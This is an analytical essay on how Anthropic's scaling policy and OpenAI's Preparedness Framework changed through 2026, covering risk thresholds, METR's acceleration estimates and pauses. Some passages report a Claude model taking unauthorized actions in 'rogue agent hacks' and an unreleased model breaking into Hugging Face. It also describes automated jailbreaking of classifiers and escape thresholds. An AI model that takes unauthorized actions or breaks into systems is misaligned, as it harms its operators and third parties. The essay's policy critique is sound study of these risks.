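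### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone may lose out and achieve little. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

Anthropic correctly says that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and it argues that society should care about the total risk rather than one company's share. This is hard to fault as a claim about outcomes, but it works poorly as a rule for companies because every developer can use it at once. A drug company cannot normally defend an unsafe drug by pointing out that its competitors sell worse ones, and if it could, they would all make the same defense.

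The next premise is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace. How far this holds depends on how the others react. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026). If so, a leader that paused might slow its rivals somewhat, because they would have less to catch up with. A mid-ranked company that paused would have less of this effect.

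Anthropic also argues that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is more convincing for a long pause than a short one. A paused company would keep its existing models and could give its researchers more time to study them, but after a year or two those models would be out of date, and the company might struggle to pay for the research.

From these premises, Anthropic concludes that a unilateral pause "could" leave the world less safe. That would happen only if the pause raised the risk from other developers by more than it lowered the risk from Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic's next model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe and its rivals' models added 4%. A pause that removed the 1% would increase the total risk only if it pushed the rivals' contribution above 5%. The policy contains no estimate of either change, and good estimates may be impossible.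 Without them, it is hard to know that the old rule was more dangerous than the new one.

I think the argument is weakest at its final step, which goes from "a pause could backfire" to "we should not promise to pause".

Anthropic's revised policy requires a pause only if there is clear evidence that the company leads or that its competitors are careful. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause as the default and added an exception for cases with strong evidence that a careless rival was about to pull ahead. Under the revised policy, Anthropic does not have to pause when the evidence is unclear, and it expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a clause applies.

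### Was the old promise unconditional?

Much of the dispute over version 3.0 was about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity and published the day version 3.0 was released. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not later abandon.

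Zvi Mowshowitz took the opposite view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also thought the exact wording of the new version deserved less attention than he would normally give such a text, because its basic design principle was flexibility.

Anthropic's own descriptions of the old policy favor the critics' reading that its promise was unconditional. In the changelog for version 2.0, the company said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the introduction to version 3.0, it wrote that the previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

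Karnofsky's point still matters, because a warning that a promise may change is different from no warning. But it also weakens the case for the rewrite. If Anthropic could already have revised the policy once a reckless competitor appeared, it could have waited for the evidence. The best reply is probably that a promise everyone expects the company to abandon under pressure is misleading, and abandoning it early is more honest. That is a decent argument for candor, but it doesn't show that the new rules are safer.

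The changelog entry for version 3.0, which GovAI considered the most significant update yet, is only two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement. The entry for version 2.0 describes eleven changes under separate headings. Anthropic openly explains the main change in the policy's introduction, but anyone looking for the smaller ones has to compare the old and new texts.

### Four small revisions in four months

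Anthropic released versions 3.1 to 3.4 between April and July 2026. These versions repeatedly changed the threshold for automated research, and most of their other changes concern who sees the Risk Reports and who checks them.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that nothing in the competitor clauses prevents it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic was already free to pause, and the addition does not oblige it to. Its web page listed this and a clearer research threshold as the version's two updates, alongside smaller edits for style and clarity. The changelog lists a third update, on how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to give comprehensive feedback on each draft. By version 3.4, Anthropic promised only to "solicit" such feedback. This wording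 allows it to ask the drafters' close colleagues, which the earlier wording arguably ruled out.

Version 3.2 tightened the rules on outside review. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered highly capable models and had significant redactions, and it merely consulted the trust when choosing reviewers. Now the trust can request a review of any report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trust also gets regular briefings. However, a review that the trust requests may be private, and a reviewer who finds the report unconvincing can criticize it but cannot stop a release.

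Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons easier to reach in one respect and harder in another, so neither version is stricter overall. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which brings in more models. But the model must also be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. This excludes models that help a great deal without replacing the specialist. The company's Roadmap page still gave the older description in October.

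Version 3.4 narrowed the internal circulation of Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest of the regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some risk-relevant information was highly sensitive and that the company was growing. This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company worried about spies, but Anthropic also relies on these employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. The fixed minimum of 200 will become a smaller share of the staff as the company grows, and the policy does not specify who chooses the 200.

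In the same version, Anthropic required itself to disclose each redaction in the public report and said it would aim to justify each one briefly. The previous report had already met this standard, so the company did not have to change its practice at first, but the rule would make a later retreat visible. Two other edits give the company more flexibility. Different outside reviewers may now read different sections, so no single reviewer has to see the whole argument, and a report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication.

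Readers can find a further loosening only by comparing versions 3.0 and 3.4 directly. Version 3.0 required a Risk Report to cover an unreleased model in internal use if it posed significantly more risk than the public models at any of the policy's thresholds, including those for weapons. Version 3.4 counts only risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and automated research. Anthropic may think its own staff are unlikely to build weapons, but the changelog doesn't give that reason.

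Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. Readers can compare this account with the changelog.

### The archive of Roadmap goals

The Roadmap has its own version history. When Anthropic completes a goal or changes it meaningfully, it moves the old wording to *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), with the original target date, the outcome and an explanation. The main page has a dated log (Anthropic, 2026), which had twelve entries by October 19, 2026. One entry corrects a mistyped deadline. The May 5 version of the Roadmap still shows the error, a target of September 15 instead of September 30 (Anthropic, 2026).

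When it introduced the Roadmap, Anthropic said it would "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it could not achieve them. Readers can use the archive to check whether it has kept to this.

| Goal | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study how data retention affects safety, by April 1, 2026 | Anthropic finished the study on March 29 and later decided not to set a follow-up goal | Met |
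| Plan an extremely secure research environment, by May 15 | It moved the deadline to September 30, then built prototypes but did not focus on physical security | Lowered, then largely met |
| Publish policy proposals, by July 1 | It declared the goal met as of July 8 | Met, perhaps a week late |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, by October 1 | It changed the wording in July and retired the goal on October 19 | Lowered, then dropped |
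| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers, by January 1, 2027 | It finished on October 6, 2026 | Met early |
| Improve security across the company, by July 1, 2027 | It added goals for data centers and computing platforms | Raised |

The early success is the best documented. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with outside participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Both tried to get past three generations of classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests and answers) on eight questions about biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The goal also mentioned chemical weapons, which this comparison did not cover.

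Ten days before the secure research environment was due, Anthropic moved the deadline. It said it wanted to put the staff and money into its broader security goal, where it expected larger benefits. It also said early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The change lowered the goal, but a choice between two security projects is a better reason than difficulty alone. By October, the company had also gone beyond the planning it had promised.

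The revised goal on Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its models should behave, is more troubling. The company had promised to publish changes to the document within 90 days of making them internally. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, internally or externally. Training can take months, so Anthropic can now keep a change private for longer.

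By October, the company had met several parts of the goal. It had kept the Constitution public, made interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) part of its alignment assessments, and tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models. But it had done less of that testing than it intended, and it gave no reason. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the Constitution because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A second run also found nothing. These results are some evidence that the check was redundant, but an ineffective check would also have found nothing. Anthropic could have tested whether the check worked by planting bad examples in the data and seeing whether it caught them.

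Anthropic retired this goal without replacing it with another for alignment, saying it wanted time to think about which goals work best. It kept the July version of the 90-day rule. Under the policy, Roadmaps will contain concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. As of October 19, the Roadmap had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none specifically for alignment.

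One of the new policy goals is for Anthropic to publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or else explain why it decided not to. This goal would be very hard to fail, because an explanation is enough to meet it.

### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

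Anthropic had taken several separate steps, though some coverage treated the change as a delayed release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, described the six weeks as a pause in releasing the latest model. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, with no fixed date. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Johnson quoted Amodei as saying that the company had also limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

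The policy probably did not require the delay to pretraining. Constantin noted that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, so the competitor clauses could in principle have applied. But Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes it hard to argue that no competitor would soon have a similar model. The other clause requires delay only if there is strong evidence that all such competitors are careful. Amodei presented the decision as one taken "proactively", not in response to an incident.

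Anthropic had paused before, for a more obvious reason. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, a Claude model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

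These decisions count against the fear that Anthropic would never stop once it was free not to. They also complicate the argument it gave for version 3.0. In November, the company held back alone in a close race and judged that this was worthwhile. Along with the delay, it moved more than 100 further employees toward alignment, security and safeguards. This is consistent with the collective-action argument if that argument is about long pauses, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the delay suggests that Anthropic could have written a middle course into the policy, such as a commitment to delay for a limited number of weeks when its safeguards are not ready, whatever its rivals do.

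A discretionary delay is also difficult for outsiders to verify. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and been due to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a publicly announced pause were fake, someone inside would probably speak out. Both points are reasonable, and public information does not settle the matter. Amodei said the delay would continue if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, which gives no measure of what would satisfy it.

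The November delay also may not have been a hard test of whether Anthropic would accept a loss. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and the company was under pressure from safety researchers and protesters. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and losing six weeks in a close race may well be expensive. Still, the old promise was meant for a time when stopping would be costly and nobody outside the company was asking for it, and a voluntary delay in November is little evidence of what Anthropic would do then.

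Amodei wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalize its new steps over time. Anthropic updated the policy's web page on December 2, two days after the essay, but still listed version 3.4 as the current text. The delay and the 14-day wait therefore remain outside the policy, and Anthropic could end either without a board vote or a changelog entry.

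## What happened to the threshold for automated AI research as models approached it?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the point at which AI systems do so much of the work of building better AI that each advance could speed up the next. The company added the threshold in October 2024 and had rewritten it four times by July 2026. In November 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold.

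### Five definitions

The table gives the test in each version and Anthropic's published reason for it. The April 2026 wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Version | What meets the threshold | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Oct 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate new risks, and might be an early sign that AI can automate research in other fields |
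| 2.1, Mar 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" | To clarify which abilities call for more than ASL-3 protections |
| 3.0, Feb 2026 | AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI | Part of the general rewrite, which replaced specific lists of controls that Anthropic had found too rigid |
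| 3.1, Apr 2026 | Either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant AI help, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend "could lead" to more acceleration | To reflect the "underlying intent" better |
| 3.4, Jul 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and more acceleration must seem likely | To exclude AI-driven gains that only offset a slowdown |

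Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used to train models, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has applied the test only to AI research, which it finds easier to assess than other fields. Faster AI research could also bring about every other danger the policy covers sooner.

By April 2026, two features of the older tests were gone. One was the lower threshold, for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. The nearest equivalent now covers a model that could replace the whole research staff, a far more advanced system. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with lighter duties, but it had not added any by July.

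The other was a fixed baseline. Version 2.2 defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power of the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold a year over that period, so the trigger was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a single year. Outsiders could at least dispute those figures. Anthropic now compares progress with the rate it would expect if AI were contributing little. Nobody can observe that rate, and outsiders have little data to estimate it.

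### What doubling the rate of progress means

In a footnote to the current policy, Anthropic illustrates the test with a year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold effective scale-up. A developer moving twice as fast would make two years of progress in one, a scale-up of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Because growth compounds, an 18-fold scale-up in one year would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. Anthropic does not commit to 9-fold as its real baseline.

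Anthropic also warns that doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, compared with 3 in a normal year. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its normal speed to double the overall rate.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, worked through the rest of the calculation and estimated that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter about equally, a given speedup in algorithms requires the square of that speedup in labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones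 run out, so after several months of accelerated progress the figure might be nearer ten. Cotra called this very uncertain.

Many productivity figures are less relevant to the threshold than they look, because a gain in productivity does not bring an equal gain in progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that AI had sped up the company's research labor by a factor of about 1.55. On Cotra's reasoning, even doubling labor would leave overall progress well short of the threshold.

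### What the July revision excluded

Anthropic rewrote the test in July after people discussing it asked whether the threshold would be met if AI progress were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic decided that such progress would not meet the threshold.

Suppose a chip shortage would have cut a developer's yearly scale-up from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. The developer would make two years of the progress expected without AI in one year, since two successive 3-fold increases make a 9-fold increase. This would satisfy that part of the April test but not the July test, because 9-fold is no faster than the developer's earlier rate.

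Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend might well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate. That is a reasonable account of the purpose, but a slowdown can end. If chips became plentiful again in the example, the yearly scale-up would jump from 9-fold to 27-fold even if the models got no better at research, and the threshold would have given no warning of how important AI had become. The company's leaders might also lose track of research done mostly by AI, even if overall progress were steady.

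Every case that meets the July test also meets the April test, but not vice versa. The July revision was therefore a loosening, though Anthropic had a reason for it. In April, the company described its changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that those to this threshold were partly substantive.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models as of July 15, a week after the new test took effect. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. It had less evidence for such judgments than before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)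 noted that the company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure differences between them.

Anthropic was less definite in the unredacted report. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

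METR had already objected to Anthropic's previous assessment, from February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had argued mainly that its models could not fully automate research, which did not rule out a large acceleration short of full automation.

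In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Even so, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

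The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. With the policy's example figures, it is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold increase in a year. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not have guessed how close that estimate was to the limit.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR conducted the review as part of a wider investigation, which it described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. They saw data on training, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work, according to Bot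 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The evaluators compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
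| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using other evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone using only public releases could still have taken the faster progress for a single jump.

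METR was less certain about the cause of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training computation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher said people now tried many more ideas because AI could implement them quickly, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

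The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit later. If so, AI research assistants need not be the cause, and the faster pace might be a one-time shift to a new steady rate. This is a serious objection because the policy requires both a plausible link to automation and a likelihood of further acceleration. METR's 80% estimate weighs against it, but much of the evidence for that estimate is secret.

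Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Commercial secrecy could plausibly improve safety here, since less careful developers could otherwise adopt faster methods. But it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

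Cotra, who had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted report, concluded in November that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation in July, so the two views do not directly contradict each other.

### The wording in the share-offering filings

Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in the documents for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. The company filed amended versions on November 2 and November 10, and Zinner traced how one of the risk warnings changed:

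- *October 26.* Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- *November 2.* It admitted that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- *November 10.* It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It removed an earlier statement that it had not placed any current model above the threshold.

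The change was easy to miss. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, found that Anthropic had also replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in much of the November 10 text, following an executive order addressed to federal agencies, so a redline would have been full of trivial edits. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

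Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on either an observed or an expected doubling.

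Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores reveal faster research only after it has produced a better model, so a company that waited for them might act too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the material it had redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

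### What Anthropic had to do next

In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Under that version, Anthropic also expected to need a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

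The current policy contains a similar security standard, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic recommends protection against attackers backed by leading states, and controls that even a company's own chief executive could not get around. Its own plan for the threshold consists of:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats and suspicious behavior;
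- systematic tests of its models' alignment;
- internal testers who find more jailbreaks than outsiders do;
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review.

Anthropic was already pursuing much of this plan as Roadmap goals and had met the jailbreak goal in October, so reaching the threshold added little new work.

Anthropic takes on two firmer duties once it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. It must get outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers the model, and the competitor clauses may require a delay. But the company's rate of progress can also meet the threshold, and that rate is not a property of any particular model. Anthropic had declared the threshold met without identifying a current model that met it, so the review duty probably did not yet apply. The competitor clauses extend to a model the company will "imminently" develop, but they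 also require strong evidence about rivals. METR's review of the August report shows that Anthropic will sometimes allow an outside review before its policy requires one.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a written case about misalignment only after a model crossed a research threshold. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the subject as practice for this. The current policy requires more in one respect, because Anthropic must now analyze misalignment in every Risk Report. But it does not have to conclude that the risk is acceptable, whereas the older case was supposed to explain how Anthropic had made the risk acceptable.

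### Repair or retreat

There is good evidence that Anthropic was trying to repair a vague definition. Researchers at Anthropic and METR found the threshold hard to apply even with access to private data, and reasonable assumptions gave answers both above and below 2. Anthropic published the question that had prompted the July change and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize." Four months later, it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, although it could have waited for more data. A company determined to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do that, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it also had legal reasons to disclose what it expected.

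The timing supports a less charitable reading. Anthropic made the test harder to meet one week before it assessed its models, when its own estimate was just below the limit. Both edits to the test went in that direction, and the company did not add the earlier thresholds it had said might be sensible. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expected labs to modify a threshold if they crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Because most of the evidence on acceleration is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the July wording changed the August assessment's result.

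On balance, the July revision looks like an attempt to fix the threshold, though it also suited Anthropic. The company had fairly little to gain from moving the threshold by then, because it had already removed the strictest duties attached to it in February.

A change in the burden of proof probably mattered more than either July edit. Under version 2.2, a model counted as having crossed a threshold if Anthropic could not rule it out, as happened with Claude Opus 4. Under the current policy, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. In August, the company privately thought it plausible that its acceleration exceeded a factor of 2. Had the old burden of proof applied to the new test, that doubt would probably have required stronger safeguards three months before the company announced meeting the threshold.

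## How has OpenAI's framework changed?

OpenAI has published only two versions of its *Preparedness Framework*, while Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy. Almost all of the changes to OpenAI's text therefore came at once, in April 2025. OpenAI has changed its practice considerably since then, especially in the summer of 2026, but it appears not to have published a third version by early December.

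### The two versions compared

The table compares the December 2023 beta with version 2. In the beta, OpenAI scored each model first without safeguards and then with them, and it based the limits on release and development on the second score.

| Obligation | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Same permissions, less detail |
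| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; AI self-improvement | Looser |
| Testing | As often as needed, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before each covered deployment, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it | Looser |
| Release | Score with safeguards must be Medium or below | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No clear ranking |
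| Further development | Score with safeguards must be High or below | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No clear ranking |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it | Looser |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The same | Unchanged |

Dropping the two lower levels changed little about what OpenAI could do, because the beta already let it release a model at Medium. The company said the lower levels had played no operational part in its work. But they gave outsiders some early warning. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, for example, rated the model Medium for persuasion, weapons and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. OpenAI still promises to publish its test results for major deployments, but it no longer publishes a grade for models below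 High.

The new release rule corrects a mistake in the beta, under which OpenAI would rerun its tests for dangerous abilities on the model with safeguards in place. A model that refuses a direct question does well on such a test, even if a simple jailbreak would extract the answer. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it. Staff now list the ways a severe harm could occur, choose safeguards for each, measure how well they work, and write up the result in a Safeguards Report.

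AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the old method was confused and found the new text clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concluded that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. The old limit of Medium was crude, but under the new text a company can claim to have sufficiently minimized the risk at any level of capability.

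OpenAI explained only part of the change in testing. The company wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. That is a good reason to automate tests, and it may also be a reason to stop using computing power as the trigger for them, if abilities can jump without more of it. But it does not explain why tests during development should become optional. If anything, faster progress is a reason to run more of them. The model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was unreleased, and OpenAI had underestimated it.

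The two versions assign decisions in nearly the same way. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI states in both versions that its leadership can also decide without the group. The board had a slightly stronger position in the earlier version, because OpenAI would consult it on the group's membership and send it documents without waiting for a request.

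The beta also assigned a Preparedness team to run tests, forecast risks and report monthly to the group, the leadership and the board. Version 2's section on decision-making assigns this team no duties. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper was right, disbanding the team would have violated the beta but probably not version 2.

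### Changes missing from the changelog

Version 2 has a changelog of twelve items. In one, OpenAI disclosed that it was giving less priority to safety drills, which the beta had recommended at least once a year. The changelog does not mention that OpenAI dropped the computing-power trigger, the monthly reports and the promise of independent audits. AI Lab Watch called the new wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest", on the grounds that OpenAI had ignored the audit promise.

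OpenAI also dropped a rule about how to change the framework, and did not list the removal among its changes. Under the beta, a team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. Now the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and makes recommendations. The old rule did not require OpenAI to publish the evidence, but it would have left an internal record of the reasons for each change, which is about as close as either version came to planning for regulatory learning.

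Several thresholds moved too, and not all in the same direction.

- *Biology and chemistry.* In the beta, a model that enabled anyone at all to create a known threat was Critical. Version 2 has no such entry at Critical, so the same model would count as High, which restricts release but does not halt development.
- *Autonomy.* A model that could survive and copy itself in the wild, or escape under prevailing security, used to be Critical. OpenAI moved self-replication to a new list of Research Categories, which it studies but for which it has set no thresholds.
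- *Cybersecurity.* A Critical model once had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Now it only has to do so in many hardened, real-world critical systems, which is easier to reach and therefore a tightening.

The cybersecurity edit mattered when OpenAI declared its model Astra Critical in September 2026. The evidence included a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, and another that took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This supports a claim about hardened systems but would hardly have shown that Astra could break all software. Astra might still have qualified under the beta, since both versions count a model that can plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a goal. Either way, OpenAI left this edit, one of its clearest tightenings, out of its changelog, so not all of the changelog's omissions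 were self-serving.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI set the Critical threshold far above Anthropic's nearest equivalent. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The two measures differ in detail, but a company moving at the roughly twofold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic would be well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, which triggers only security controls. A model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

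### The removal of persuasion

In the beta, a model reached High for persuasion if its content could match the effect of a "country-wide change agent". It reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI wrote at the time that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in version 2. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company argued that persuasion does not fit its new criteria for tracked categories and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

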